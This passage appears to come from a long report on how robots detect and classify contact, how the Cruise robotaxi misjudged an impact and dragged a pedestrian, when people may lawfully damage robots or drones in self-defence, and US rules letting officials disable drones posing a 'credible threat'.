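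This doesn't work near the base. If only the first joint registers a torque, say 6 N·m, the cause could be 20 N applied 0.3 metres from the joint or 60 N at 0.1 metres. A more general method, used in *Adaptive Motion Planning via Contact-Based Intent Inference for Human-Robot Collaboration* (Song, Liang and Zheng, 2025), is to try points along the segment and calculate which force at each would best explain the readings. The results can be quite precise in easy conditions. *Collision Isolation and Identification Using Proprioceptive Sensing for Parallel Robots* (2023) reports errors of up to 3 cm and 4 N after 50 milliseconds, for a robot that moves only in a plane and assuming the force is at right angles to the part it hits.

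### Guidance, collision and clamping

The simplest way to tell a guiding push from a collision is to measure how fast the force rises. *A Virtual Sensor for Collision Detection and Distinction with Conventional Industrial Robots* describes two observers, one for sudden changes in torque and one for slow changes. When a worker deliberately dragged the arm, the observer for sudden changes stayed below its threshold.

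A learned classifier replaces hand-made rules for telling kinds of contact apart. Engineers record short stretches of data from the robot's joints, label each with the kind of contact, and train a neural network to predict the label. The network can use patterns across all the joints that nobody would think to write into a rule, but it can only output labels it was trained on.

How fast a force rises is an unreliable guide to its purpose. Someone who grabs a robot's arm to stop it hitting a colleague causes a sudden jump in force, while a robot arm slowly pressing a person against a wall causes the same gradual rise as a guiding hand. Mistakes about clamping matter most, because a trapped person needs the robot to let go. *SafePR* (2025) tested a network on a parallel robot, in which several legs support one platform. The network correctly classified 85% of collisions but only 80% of clampings.

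### Three studies of touch

Song, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Tactile Gesture Recognition with Built-in Joint Sensors for Industrial Robots*, trained networks to recognise a tap, a push and a grab from the joint sensors of a Franka research arm. A glove with pressure sensors recorded when each touch began and ended. The team compared several ways of presenting the data to the networks, including the raw signal and a spectrogram, which shows how the strength of each frequency changes over time. They tested the networks first in the arm pose used for training, then in a new pose after training on three others.

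| Input to the network | Gestures correct, same pose | Gestures correct, new pose | Contacts missed, new pose | False contacts, new pose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spectrogram | 95.7% | 95.8% | 2.0% | 4.6% |
| Raw signal | 92.4% | 71.2% | 2.0% | 6.9% |

The spectrogram network worked well in the new pose, but the raw-signal network failed on 37% of taps and 42% of grabs. Even the spectrogram network's false contacts could be a nuisance, though. If it wrongly registered contact 4.6% of the time when nobody was touching the robot, that would add up to nearly three minutes in every hour. The real figure would probably be lower, because some of these errors occur when the network keeps registering contact just after a touch has ended.

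The labels limit what the study can show about hostility. All the touches were deliberate. The label "single tap" covers a pat, a poke and a slap, so even a network with perfect accuracy would not distinguish a friendly pat from an angry slap.

In *Multi-Class Human/Object Detection on Robot Manipulators using Proprioceptive Sensing*, Hehli, Heiniger and colleagues (2025) tried to identify what the robot had hit. Earlier classifiers sorted contacts into soft and hard and treated soft ones as human, which risks mistaking a bony part of the body for an object. The team made the same type of arm hit a dummy human arm, a PVC tube and aluminium profiles. They trained networks on 255 contacts and validated them on another 120. In real-time tests, the best network identified 91.11% of contacts correctly.

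That is encouraging for so little data, but the tests repeated the movements used in training and changed only where the object stood. The "human" was always a dummy arm, so the result is little evidence of how the system would perform on a shin or a skull. Overall accuracy also counts all mistakes equally, although mistaking a person for aluminium is much worse than the reverse. The system steadies its answer by taking a vote among 8 to 15 predictions, which needs roughly 130 to 230 milliseconds. An arm moving at 0.5 m/s travels 6 to 12 cm in that time, so the answer comes too late to soften the impact and can only guide what the robot does next.

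*LiHRA* (Plahl, Katranis and colleagues, 2025) is a dataset of recordings of a person working beside a robot arm. It combines laser scans with the positions of the person's head, hands and shoulders and the state of the robot's joints. It covers handing over boxes, polishing them and standing nearby, each in a safe version and one that ends in a collision. The 4,431 scans, taken at about ten a second, cover roughly seven minutes. The paper provides data for training other systems and a method for scoring risk, so it reports no classification accuracy.

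The accidents in *LiHRA* were acted, and the researchers told the actor to behave as if the robot had hit them completely by accident. Someone who knows that a blow is coming may tense up or flinch early. Genuine accidents are hard to collect. Plahl and colleagues note that one earlier dataset contains some minor unintended collisions, but these are too few and too slight for their purpose.

None of the three studies includes a real accident or a hostile touch, so a buyer cannot use their accuracy figures to estimate how often a robot would recognise either one.

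### What a force curve leaves out

Joint sensors can show that a contact happened, roughly where, how hard it was and how long it lasted. Software can also match the contact to the closest of a few kinds of touch it was trained on. This research usually distinguishes accidental from intentional contact, which is not enough to identify hostility, because a guiding push and a malicious shove are both intentional.

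The same force can have different causes. An angry adult who shoves a robot with an average of 100 N for 0.2 seconds gives it an impulse of 20 newton-seconds. A 60 kg adult who stumbles against the robot and loses 0.33 m/s of speed gives it the same impulse, as does a 20 kg child who runs up at 1 m/s and grabs hold. If the force rises and falls in the same way over the same time, the robot's sensors will record the same curve for all three.

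In other cases the curve gives some evidence, but usually not much. Suppose that one touch in 1,000 is hostile, and that 80% of hostile touches and 10% of harmless ones are hard and sudden. The likelihood ratio is 8, so a hard, sudden touch raises the probability of hostility from 0.1% to about 0.8%.

Better evidence has to come from outside the force curve. A camera might show that the person tripped or was looking the other way. What people said beforehand and the sequence of contacts may also help. If the robot backs away and the person follows and keeps hitting it, the blows are probably aimed at the robot, since people seldom bump into the same robot repeatedly by accident. Even this can mislead, because a child who wants another hug will also follow the robot. *PhantomTac* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) shows that someone can also make touch sensors register contact forces that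 do not exist.

Assuming that every touch is friendly also causes problems. The planner of Song, Liang and Zheng treats a contact as a correction from a person who has seen a danger the robot missed. In a demonstration for *SixthSense* (2026), a person pulls a humanoid's arm to make it stand up. Both approaches make sense with a trained partner, but in a shop the same software could mistake a toddler's tug for an instruction.

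### The Cruise collision

On 2 October 2023, a driverless taxi run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, seriously harmed a pedestrian in San Francisco because it misclassified an impact. She had crossed against the signal and stopped in the lane of a Nissan, whose driver hit her and knocked her into the taxi's path. The taxi ran over her, stopped, and then drove on with her underneath.

Cruise commissioned the technical investigation from the engineering consultancy Exponent and published it in a filing with a California regulator (Cruise, 2024). The Cruise car had tracked the woman correctly until the Nissan struck her, 2.9 seconds before the Cruise car did. As she tumbled, the software identified her only intermittently, and it last recognised her as a pedestrian 0.3 seconds before the second impact. The car began to brake only because it detected something in the road ahead, and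 it hit her at 18.6 mph.

The collision system correctly detected an impact but got its location wrong. It worked out which side of the car had been hit from the positions of objects tracked just before the impact. The woman was lying so close to the front that the laser sensors could detect only her raised leg, which was bent towards the next lane. The software therefore placed her beside the car and recorded a side impact.

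That mistake determined the response. After a frontal collision, the car would have made an emergency stop and stayed there. After a side collision, which the software rated as less severe, it was supposed to pull over in the outermost lane, out of the way of traffic. The car was already in that lane, but its map marked the lane's edge wrongly, so the software did not treat the car's position as a valid place to stop.

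The car stopped 1.78 seconds after hitting her and set off again about a twentieth of a second later, dragging her about 20 feet (6 metres) at up to 7.7 mph (12 km/h). A side camera had her feet and lower legs in view throughout, and the software briefly detected them but didn't identify or track them. Her body resisted the movement and made a wheel spin. The software eventually registered the mismatch between the wheels as a fault, and the car stopped for good 8.8 seconds after the impact. Without that fault, it might have dragged her up to 100 feet, according to *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024).

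The Cruise car dragged the pedestrian because its software misjudged where she was and so responded wrongly to the impact. The car had also failed to recognise her as a person, as Uber's car did in the Tempe crash. But Exponent found that this did not affect what the Cruise car did after the impact, because its collision system treated everything except vehicles and other large objects as a possible person.

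Koopman, a safety engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, argues that the car should at least have needed a remote operator's permission before moving again. This seems right. Remote staff were connected within about five seconds of the impact, so the wait would have been short. A stationary car in a live lane is still a hazard, and San Francisco had already complained about Cruise cars that blocked traffic and emergency crews. But if dragging a trapped person is 1,000 times as bad as blocking a lane briefly, the car should stay put whenever the chance that someone is underneath exceeds about 0.1%. The chance is surely higher than that when a car has hit something that isn't a vehicle and can no longer find it.

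Koopman also criticises the industry's term for the state the car was trying to reach, a "minimal risk condition". The term means a stable stop that lowers the risk of a crash, though not necessarily to the minimum. Staying where it had already stopped would have been the least risky option for the woman under the car.

### Stop, yield, retreat or stay still

The right reaction to one kind of contact can injure someone in another.

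| Contact | Suitable reaction | Harmful mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Guiding push | Yield to the hand | Resisting, so that the person has to fight the arm |
| Bump against someone free to move | Stop or retreat | Carrying on into a second blow |
| Body part clamped by an arm | Retreat to release it | Stopping rigidly and keeping the person trapped |
| Someone holding on to avoid a fall | Stay still | Yielding or retreating, so that the person falls |
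| Someone under or caught in a machine | Stay still until a person has checked | Driving on |
| Deliberate blow | Stop or retreat, and call for help | Treating an innocent person as an attacker |

Stopping is the usual reaction to contact. Haddadin and colleagues call it the simplest one but warn that a stopped robot may block a person's way or hold them in place. A worker who wants to adjust the arm needs it to give way. In one scenario in *FMG- and RNN-Based Estimation of Motor Intention of Upper-Limb Motion*, the robot stops work after an intentional touch and releases its brakes so that the worker can move the joints by hand. Releasing the brakes would be a bad response to someone who had grabbed the arm to keep their balance, and the two contacts may produce similar sensor readings.

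A robot often has to react before it can tell whether a touch is accidental, intended or hostile. The humanoid in *ReflexArc* (2026), a Unitree G1 in a tactile suit, pulls away within 10 milliseconds of a dangerous contact. Such a contact becomes clearly distinguishable only two or three sensor frames after it begins. That is too late, according to the paper, so the robot has to react to the first faint signal. The control software then continues the retreat while trying to avoid a second collision.

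For most robot arms, a good compromise is to stop at once, hold position gently enough that a person can push free, and choose what to do next once there is better evidence. A short stop does little harm in most of the cases in the table, and a gentle hold limits the harm if someone is trapped. Humanoids can fall if they stop abruptly or go limp. In *Collision detection, isolation and identification for humanoids*, Vorndamme, Schappler and Haddadin (2017) therefore stress that engineers must design the reaction carefully to keep the robot stable.

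Stopping or backing away is a suitable first reaction whether a customer has punched the robot or tripped over it. Hostility matters more in the next minute, when the robot may need to call a guard, save its recordings or keep its distance from that customer. By then, a camera or an attendant can provide context that the joint sensors could not. Only a robot permitted to answer a blow with force would have to judge hostility before reacting, and whether to permit that is a separate legal question.

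## When a person may defend themselves against a robot

Someone who fears a robot may have only a second or two to react, which is too little time to check whether it is dangerous. The law makes some allowance for this, so a person who breaks a robot in self-defence may commit no crime and owe its owner nothing, even if the robot turns out to have been harmless. Courts developed these rules for people, animals and ordinary objects, and have recently applied similar ones to drones. It is still partly uncertain how they would apply them to a humanoid robot on a pavement.

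### The legal test

American self-defence law varies by state, but Zhu and colleagues identify two main requirements. The person must reasonably believe that physical harm is imminent, and the response must be proportionate to the threat.

A reasonable belief is one that a sensible person in the same position could hold, even if it proves false. In judging this, a court may consider the person's history, such as earlier abuse or a threat from moments before. Harm is imminent if it is happening or about to happen, which rules out pre-emptive blows and revenge. The harm must also be physical, because American common law has not accepted an invasion of privacy as grounds for self-defence. Between people, proportionality means that a punch doesn't normally justify lethal force, though the rules can be looser for people in their own homes. Most states impose no duty to retreat.

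Other legal systems differ on several of these points. English criminal law accepts an honest belief even if it is unreasonable, as long as the force would have been reasonable had the belief been true. In an English civil claim, the mistake must also be reasonable. Section 228 of the German Civil Code allows a person to damage or destroy someone else's property to avert a danger that the property poses, if this is necessary and the damage is not out of proportion to the danger. Someone who is to blame for the danger may still break the object but has to pay for it. If the humanoid in Saratov did kick at the customer who had shoved it, he could have knocked it over under the German rule, but he would probably have had to pay for the damage because he shoved it first.

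### The case for excusing a mistake

Zhu and colleagues argue that a person can be justified in destroying a robot that was never going to hurt anyone. Their argument has three premises:

1. A person may act on a mistaken belief, provided that the belief is reasonable.
2. Because a robot is only property, destroying it can be proportionate even to a fairly minor threat.
3. People have no settled expectations of how robots behave, so a fear that would be unreasonable towards a person may be reasonable towards a robot.

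The allowance for mistakes is ordinary law and hardly controversial. The property premise is strong when the feared injury is serious. In the earlier example with a $20,000 robot and a $1 million injury, even 98% certainty didn't justify the robot using force to protect itself. When a person defends themselves against the robot, destroying it does $20,000 of damage whether or not the threat is real, so it is worthwhile if the chance of the injury is above 2%. Courts don't calculate like this, but the difference explains why a mistake about a robot is much easier to excuse than a mistake about a person.

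The same calculation comes out differently when the feared harm is slight. If avoiding a bruise is worth $500, destroying the robot costs more than it saves, even when the bruise is certain. A person may still act to avoid the bruise, but a push would usually be enough.

Zhu and colleagues base the premise about expectations partly on a 2012 experiment by Sardar, Joosse and others. Participants trusted a robot more when it approached quickly, but a human more when the human approached slowly. They also stepped back or shifted their gaze more often when a robot came too close than when a person did. So a robot that copies human manners may still alarm people, and they can't rely on what they know of human behaviour to judge it.

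### The robot behind, the robot in front and the robot on the ground

Zhu and colleagues apply the argument to three hypothetical encounters and conclude that self-defence would be justified in all of them. They seem to reach this conclusion too quickly, because they mostly explain why a person would be afraid, and a person can be afraid without reasonably believing that harm is imminent.

In one case, a robot quietly follows a tired person walking home at night, keeping a constant distance, which its designers consider polite, and eventually speeds up to overtake. While the distance stays constant, nothing is about to happen, and the walker has time to turn round or cross the road. Once the robot speeds up, something that has been following the walker for minutes is closing in from behind in the dark. If the walker hits it then, before seeing what it is, a jury should accept that as self-defence.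 It would be much harder to excuse a walker who turned round, recognised a knee-high delivery robot and kicked it over as it passed.

In a similar case in Macau in March 2026, a woman looking at her phone noticed a humanoid robot behind her, according to CBS News' *Woman hospitalized after being startled by humanoid robot*. The robot never touched her, but her heart was racing and she needed hospital treatment. The police reminded the man operating it not to alarm passers-by. If she had pushed the robot away in the first second, she would have had a good claim of self-defence. The widely shared video shows her a little later, shouting at the robot while it waved its arms and a crowd watched. By then she could see what it was and could have walked away, so her claim would have been weaker, though a waving metal arm within reach might still have justified a push.

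The encounter at the bus stop gives the weakest justification for self-defence. A robot that tracks people's gaze tries to stay in the centre of a waiting passenger's view so that its movements are easy to see. The passenger, who is trying to read the numbers on the buses, finds it in the way and becomes frightened as it approaches. Being stared at and obstructed is unpleasant but not physically harmful. If the robot kept coming after the passenger had stepped back and told it to stop, a push to keep it at arm's length would be reasonable, but smashing it would not be unless it did something more dangerous.

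If a legged robot bumps into someone at a blind corner and then sits down, pushing it away during the bump is easy to justify. Hitting it after it has sat down needs a new reason, because a seated robot is usually less able to hurt anyone. A person who has never seen the machine before might briefly mistake its folding legs for a crouch before a leap, which is a plausible excuse for one quick kick but not for several.

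*Scientists Create New Humanoid Robot That Flinches in Fear* (Tangermann, 2026) describes a promotional video in which Agility Robotics' humanoid, Digit 5, drops to its knees when a person comes round a corner. Depending on what it detects, the robot may instead move aside or stand still. Agility sells its humanoids to workplaces, where employees can learn what the movement means, but a shopper meeting the robot for the first time could easily misread it.

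### How people react to an approaching robot

Experiments give some idea of when a robot's approach begins to bother people. In the most detailed recent one, Gao, Zhu and Zhuang (2026), in *CALM*, had a small humanoid (1.18 metres tall, about 30 kg) walk straight towards each of 41 seated volunteers at 0.4 m/s. The volunteers clicked a mouse to stop the robot when it was as close as they found comfortable. The team tested four arm postures in rooms 2.5 and 5 metres wide. Distances in the table are in centimetres.

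| Arm posture | Reach in front of torso | Average stopping distance, narrow room | Average stopping distance, wide room | Distance acceptable to 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hanging down | 0 | 62 | 66 | 88 |
| Bent | 25 | 68 | 76 | 118 |
| Partly extended | 35 | 76 | 79 | 126 |
| Straight out | 45 | 98 | 98 | 147 |

Volunteers stopped the robot 31 to 36 cm further away when its arms were straight out than when they hung down. The distances were measured from the robot's centre to the chair's, and the outstretched arms added 45 cm of reach, so the volunteers let the hands come about 9 to 14 cm closer than they had let the torso come. The measurements therefore don't establish that outstretched arms look threatening, and Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their design can't separate the effect of the robot's size from the effect of its posture. However, the volunteers' average comfort score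 did fall when the arms were outstretched, from about 4.2 to 3.0 on a seven-point scale.

These distances should not be read as legal limits. The volunteers stopped the robot when they were no longer comfortable, not when they expected it to hurt them. They were also mostly young, came from a university community, and could halt the robot with a click. A pedestrian who could not stop the robot that way might feel threatened sooner.

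Robots may look more reassuring at night than by day. Jang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Robots in the City*, showed 25 people pairs of AI-generated pictures of the same Seoul street, with and without a robot, and asked which looked safer. People chose the street with the humanoid over the empty one 19% of the time by day and 37% at night, so most still preferred the empty street. For a wheeled delivery robot, the figures were 51% and 68%. But respondents had read beforehand that the humanoid patrolled the street and helped pedestrians, and seeing a picture of a robot ahead is very different from being followed by one at night.

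Jang and colleagues also asked two AI models the same question, and the models answered as invented residents of matching age and sex. The models chose the humanoid over the delivery robot in only 4% and 7% of cases, compared with 24% for the real people. A company that tests its robots' appearance on simulated pedestrians could therefore badly misjudge the public's reaction.

Legged robots can also cause measurable stress. *Human Stress Response and Perceived Safety during Encounters with Quadruped Robots* (Gupta, Shin and colleagues, 2024) recorded people's heart signals and the electrical activity of their skin during encounters with four-legged robots. Stress was higher than at rest, higher with several robots than with one, and higher when a robot was navigating than when it was searching. In *Safe Spot* (2024), people's ratings of how safe a four-legged robot was depended on whether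 it behaved dominantly or submissively, but there was no significant difference in how they walked around it.

That last result makes it risky to predict people's behavior from their questionnaire answers. None of these experiments measured the point at which people expect to be injured or would hit a robot, and an ethics committee would probably object to one that did. Jurors will have to rely mostly on their own sense of what was frightening.

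### How long unfamiliarity can excuse people

Zhu and colleagues describe the standard of reasonableness as lower for robots. It would be better to keep the standard as it is and recognise that people know less about robots, since a jury already considers what a sensible person could believe on the information available. Under the existing standard, ignorance would stop being an excuse once most people knew better, whereas a special lower standard would last until a court or legislature changed it.

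That will probably happen at different times for different machines. A student who passes delivery robots every day can't plausibly mistake one for an attacker just because it overtakes them, but might well be alarmed if a humanoid did the same. A warehouse worker trained on the Digit 5 has less excuse than a visitor for kicking it when it kneels. A new model or a software update that changes how a robot moves could make it unfamiliar again, even to experienced people.

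People may not get used to robots quickly. In *Empirical Prediction of Pedestrian Comfort in Mobile Robot Pedestrian Encounters* (2026), 32 volunteers repeatedly walked towards a robot in a corridor 3.2 metres wide. The robot approached at 1.4 or 2.8 m/s, and the volunteers did not know that a person was controlling it. Their comfort ratings did not rise over successive trials. This suggests that one or two encounters may not be enough, though it is weak evidence about how people would react after years of sharing a pavement with robots.

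Knowing more can also make fear more reasonable. Someone who has read about the girl in Xiangyang who lost four teeth has better reason to keep a performing humanoid at a distance than someone who thinks such robots are toys.

A good objection to excusing force because the target is unfamiliar is that people have used the same reasoning to excuse violence against strangers whose appearance or habits they did not understand. When the target is a robot, the robot's owner loses money but no innocent person is injured, which is a reason to accept the excuse only for machines.

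### Vandals, operators and passengers

Zhu and colleagues' argument does not excuse vandalism. A vandal doesn't believe he is in danger, and someone who chases a retreating robot can hardly say that harm was imminent. He could lie about being afraid, but the robot's cameras will often show who approached whom. A person who honestly but unreasonably thinks every robot is about to attack is a harder case. The American test gives that person no defence. English criminal law might, if the force would have been reasonable against a robot that really was attacking.

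Having a remote operator makes very little difference to whether breaking a robot is proportionate, because breaking it doesn't injure the operator. But the operator may be able to hear a shout and stop the machine, so a frightened person should usually shout first if nothing suggests immediate danger. If an operator deliberately steers a robot at someone, the victim may break it. Hitting the operator falls under the stricter rules for force against people, and would have to be necessary to stop the attack.

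Whether force against a robot is proportionate depends heavily on whether the robot is carrying a passenger. Tipping over a robotic wheelchair could badly hurt its user, and disabling a moving robotaxi could hurt everyone in it. The person using force then has to weigh the danger the robot poses against harm to innocent people, not just damage to property. The same applies to bystanders. Pushing over a 90 kg humanoid in a crowd could crush a child, so stepping back may be the only reasonable response unless the threat is serious.

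### Trespassing and spying drones

Froomkin and Colangelo (2015), in *Self-Defense Against Robots and Drones*, take it as obvious that people may defend themselves against a real physical attack by a robot, and concentrate on trespass and on robots that seem to be spying. They had summarised a draft of their argument in 2014 in *Self-defense against overflying drones*, a post on the legal blog The Volokh Conspiracy.

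When only property is at stake, they explain, the defender generally may not do more damage than the threatened property is worth, with some allowance for decisions made in haste. A drone that crosses a garden does almost no damage, so the garden's owner may not destroy it. In a town, shooting at a drone also endangers the neighbours. Even a human trespasser must generally be asked to leave before the owner uses any force, unless asking would be useless, according to a standard summary of American tort law quoted in another post on The Volokh Conspiracy.

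In this comparison of values, the defender has to guess what the robot is worth, so an expensive-looking robot has more protection than a cheap-looking one. This would give manufacturers a reason to make their robots look expensive. Froomkin remarked in an interview with GE that the fancier a drone looks, the less right anyone has to damage it.

Froomkin and Colangelo would allow much more force against spying. A drone that records a family through a bedroom window will be gone long before a court can act, and the harm is hard to value or undo. People on the ground can't tell what a drone is recording, so Froomkin and Colangelo think destroying it may often be reasonable even if it recorded nothing, at least while drones are new and no bystander is at risk. Ryan Calo, another robot law specialist, takes a narrower view in Stanford CIS's *Can you shoot down a drone on your land?*. He thinks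 a person who shoots down a drone would probably be safe from a counterclaim only if the drone threatened someone's body, or perhaps property.

Calo's view is the safer guide for people who encounter ground robots. Nearly every delivery robot carries cameras, so if having a camera were enough to justify destroying a robot, anyone could smash delivery robots on any street. The argument that spying justifies force is much stronger for a drone hovering over a private garden.

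A California small-claims court rejected a defence of this kind in 2015. In November 2014, Brett McBay had his son shoot down a home-built drone belonging to a neighbour, Eric Joe. McBay believed it was photographing his three children, according to Quartz's *Shooting down drones in the US will cost you, rules court*, but Joe said it carried no camera. Joe's GPS data put it above his parents' walnut orchard, as BBC's *Court decides wrangle over shot-down drone* reports. The court found that McBay had acted unreasonably regardless of where the drone was, and awarded Joe $850. In a blog post, *Drone Shooting in the News* (2015), Froomkin agrees that McBay should pay if the drone was not over his land, but disagrees that its location is irrelevant, because over McBay's own land the answer would depend on what he reasonably thought the drone was doing and whether the shot endangered anyone. Froomkin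 seems right, and a small-claims ruling doesn't bind other courts.

In July 2015, William Merideth of Kentucky shot down a drone that he believed was over his property. A state judge dismissed the criminal charges, ruling that he had a right to shoot. The drone's owner then sued in federal court. MoFo's *In a Victory for the “Drone Slayer,” Federal Judge Rejects Pilot’s Attempt* explains that a judge dismissed the lawsuit in March 2017 without deciding who was right, because the case did not belong in federal court.

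On 24 April 2019, a court in Riesa, Germany, took a position close to that of Froomkin and Colangelo. A drone had flown over a family's garden and followed the mother, frightening the children. The father shouted a warning and then destroyed the drone with an air rifle, according to the law firm Pinsent Masons. The pilot was next door, hidden by tall hedges. The court acquitted the father under section 228, treating the invasion of privacy as a danger he did not have to tolerate. TLfDI's *Private Kameradrohne über fremdem Privatgrundstück verletzt Privatsphäre* (2019), from the data-protection commissioner of Thuringia, gives the drone's value as €1,500. The court considered the loss proportionate, partly because the family had screened its whole garden from view. The commissioner warned that the decision rested on the facts of one case and advised against shooting at drones.

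An American in the father's position could also face federal charges. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) classes drones as aircraft (Fortune, 2015), and wilfully destroying an aircraft is a federal crime with a maximum sentence of 20 years. Prosecutors do use this law. A Florida man who shot at a sheriff's drone in March 2025 was sentenced to 15 months in prison and had to pay $8,200, according to WFTV's *Ocala man receives 15-month prison sentence for shooting at police drone*. Legal Newsline's *Mexican national sentenced for attempted aircraft destruction and drug trafficking* (2025) reports a 117-month sentence that also covered drug offences. Reason's *Florida Man Sentenced to 4 Years in Federal Prison* explains that a third man, who shot down a police drone, got four years solely for having a gun as a convicted felon.

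All three drones belonged to the police, so these cases are poor evidence of what would happen to someone who destroyed a private drone that was about to hit a child. A robot on the ground is not an aircraft, so even a $20,000 humanoid lacks the federal protection that a cheap toy drone has.

### Making robots less alarming

Froomkin and Colangelo trace most of these problems to uncertainty about what a robot can do, and propose that every mobile robot carry lights, a registration number and warning markings that show, for example, whether it has a camera. Aerial robots would also carry a radio tag. Since 2023 the FAA has required most drones to broadcast an identifier and their position, which meets part of the proposal, but the broadcast doesn't indicate whether the drone has a camera.

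Lights and a quiet sound would help a good deal in the scenario where the robot follows a walker at night, because the walker would know much earlier what was behind them. Zhu and colleagues also suggest limits on ground robots at night, modelled on the FAA's restrictions on night flying. The FAA relaxed those restrictions in 2021 and now lets trained commercial pilots fly at night with an anti-collision light. Requiring lights seems a better model for pavements too, since lights could prevent most of the problem without stopping useful deliveries, as a ban would.

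Markings could also reduce people's legal protection. Froomkin and Colangelo suggest that if a robot carries a standard declaration of harmlessness, the law should presume that force against it is unreasonable, with heavy penalties for false declarations. But a declaration can only describe how a robot was built. The humanoid in Urumqi had no weapon, so it could have carried a truthful declaration while it kicked the boy. Any presumption should not apply when the robot is visibly acting dangerously, or when a frightened person could not have read the declaration.

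Froomkin and Colangelo also want a complete ban on armed robots in the United States. A ban would let people more safely assume that an unfamiliar robot at a distance is harmless. It would do little about the danger at close range, where a heavy humanoid can injure someone just by falling.

Better legibility would prevent more misunderstandings, since people would not have to learn a code of colours or symbols. Researchers measure it by asking people to predict a robot's next movement, and Zhu and colleagues cite studies in which more legible robots made people feel safer. But a technique that works in one place can fail in another. The robot at the bus stop alarmed the passenger because it made itself so conspicuous. Designers should focus on showing where the robot is going. A robot behind someone at night could slow down and let the gap grow, or pass early, leaving plenty of room.

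Another simple measure is for a humanoid to lower its arms before coming close. From the arm experiment, Gao and colleagues calculate that a robot with its arms straight out could stop at 1.47 metres, lower them and then approach to 1.10 metres, while keeping to distances that at least 80% of people accept. They have not tested this on people, who might also find the sudden arm movement alarming.

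Finally, Zhu and colleagues want robot companies to state publicly that a person's safety always comes before the robot's, even if the robot is destroyed. This would be easy to do and might reassure people who worry about being sued. But it wouldn't clarify when force is justified, and a company's statement doesn't bind a shop that owns the robot. It would be more useful for owners to promise not to seek payment from anyone who damages a robot in reasonable fear, and to release the robot's recordings if they dispute that claim. Vandals would gain little from this promise, because the recordings would usually expose them.

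## When officials may treat a drone as a threat

An American who shoots down a drone may go to prison for destroying an aircraft, and police officers once faced much the same risk. The Congressional Research Service's *Regulating State, Local, Tribal, and Territorial Law Enforcement Actions* (2026) explains that jamming a drone or intercepting its signals could also break federal laws on hacking and wiretapping. Since 2018 Congress has exempted some officials from these laws when they act against a "credible threat". What counts as a credible threat now determines, for example, whether a sheriff's deputy at a football game may take control of someone else's drone.

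### How the standard changed

The Preventing Emerging Threats Act of 2018 gave the exemption to the Departments of Justice and Homeland Security. Their officers could track, jam, seize or destroy a drone if this was necessary to deal with a credible threat to a designated facility or event. The Department of Justice's *Guidance Regarding Department Activities to Protect Certain Facilities or Assets* (2020) defined "credible threat" for that department's own agencies. A drone posed a credible threat if officials reasonably believed, based on the totality of the circumstances, that its activity might have one of seven results if nobody stopped it, including physical injury, property damage and unauthorised surveillance.

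"Unlawful activity" also counted, including breaches of aviation regulations and even of state nuisance laws. A hobbyist's drone that strayed a few metres into restricted airspace over a courthouse could therefore count as a credible threat without endangering anyone. Other limits partly offset this. Only high-risk sites qualified, agencies normally had to apply at least 30 days ahead, and they had to consider buying equipment that would produce few false positives. The Attorney General also asked them to be sensitive to the effect on legitimate flights, including press flights.

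The SAFER SKIES Act of December 2025 let state, local, tribal and territorial police and prison agencies act against drones too, but only against a credible threat. At the same time, Congress loosened the test for federal agencies, which no longer always need a credible threat. Under the U.S. Code's *Protection of certain facilities and assets from unmanned aircraft*, they may now also act where necessary to "enforce the law" or "protect the public". Both powers expire in late 2031.

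The two departments then wrote a new definition for the local agencies in an interim final rule, which took effect on 1 July 2026. They skipped the usual advance consultation, citing a deadline in the Act and urgent public safety needs, according to the law firm Crowell & Moring's summary, *DOJ and DHS Issue Interim Final Rule* (2026).

| Source of the test | Who may act | What they need |
|---|---|---|
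| 2018 Act and 2020 guidance | Justice Department agencies | A reasonable belief that a drone may cause harm, disruption or a breach of the law at a protected site |
| 2025 Act | Justice and Homeland Security | A need to enforce the law, protect the public or deal with a credible threat to a protected site |
| 2025 Act and 2026 rule | Trained local police and prison officers | A reasonable conclusion that a drone poses an "articulable risk", plus a current indicator before disabling it |

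### The new definition, part by part

Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Purpose and scope* (2026), a credible threat exists if the circumstances known to the operator of the counter-drone system would lead a reasonable person in that position to conclude that a drone poses an articulable risk. The risk must be to the safety or security of people, facilities, large public events, critical infrastructure or prisons.

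The "totality of circumstances" means the operator weighs all the evidence together. This should include evidence that the drone is harmless, such as a registration number that belongs to a local surveyor. One strong indicator is enough to treat the drone as a threat.

The reasonable person in this test has the official's training and experience, so a trained official has less excuse than an untrained householder for mistaking a common camera drone for a weapon. But training on drone attacks may make ordinary flights look more suspicious, and a court may be reluctant to second-guess a specialist. Only the facts known at the time count, so acting on a reasonable mistake is lawful under this test even if the drone turns out to be a toy.

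An articulable risk is one that the officer can explain with reasons, so a hunch is not enough. American police need similarly articulable facts to stop someone briefly in the street, a lower standard than for an arrest. The drone rule sets no minimum probability. Unlike the law of private self-defence, which generally requires imminent physical harm, it also covers harm that is neither imminent nor physical, so illegal spying on a secure site can qualify. The pilot doesn't have to intend anything, so a drone with a failing motor above a crowd, which is a hazard in the engineer's sense, can also be a credible threat.

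The rule gives a list of possible indicators, most of which have ordinary explanations.

| Indicator | Possible harmless explanation |
|---|---|
| Flight in restricted airspace | The pilot did not check for restrictions |
| Approach towards a protected place | The drone is passing over it or photographing something nearby |
| No response to warnings | The warning did not reach the pilot, or the radio link has failed |
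| Evasive movement | Wind, obstacle avoidance or an automatic return to the launch point |
| Unusual payload | A home-made camera mount or a scientific instrument |
| Repeated flights at the same place | A different pilot who likes the same view |

Specific intelligence about a planned attack also counts and is usually much stronger evidence than any of the other signs, which can share a single cause. A drone that loses its radio link may stray into restricted airspace, ignore warnings and move erratically, so an officer should not count these as three independent signs of hostility.

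The 2026 definition improves on the 2020 one in one respect. It treats breaking an aviation rule as evidence of a threat, whereas the earlier guidance treated a possible breach as sufficient. The change will matter less if officers readily decide that a single breach is strong enough evidence by itself.

### Why disabling a drone takes more evidence

An officer needs a current indicator that a particular drone poses a risk before jamming it, seizing control of it or destroying it. Detecting drones or warning their pilots requires only a reasonable basis to anticipate that one or more drones will pose a risk. A police force can therefore switch on a radio detector at a stadium before any drone appears.

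It would make little sense to require more for detection, since nobody can have evidence about a particular drone before noticing it. The possible harms also differ. Intercepting a control signal intrudes on the pilot's privacy, and a needless warning is a nuisance, but a disabled drone can fall on someone and a jammer can disrupt other people's communications. (Cameras, microphones and radar don't need the exemption at all, so officers may use them without finding a credible threat.)

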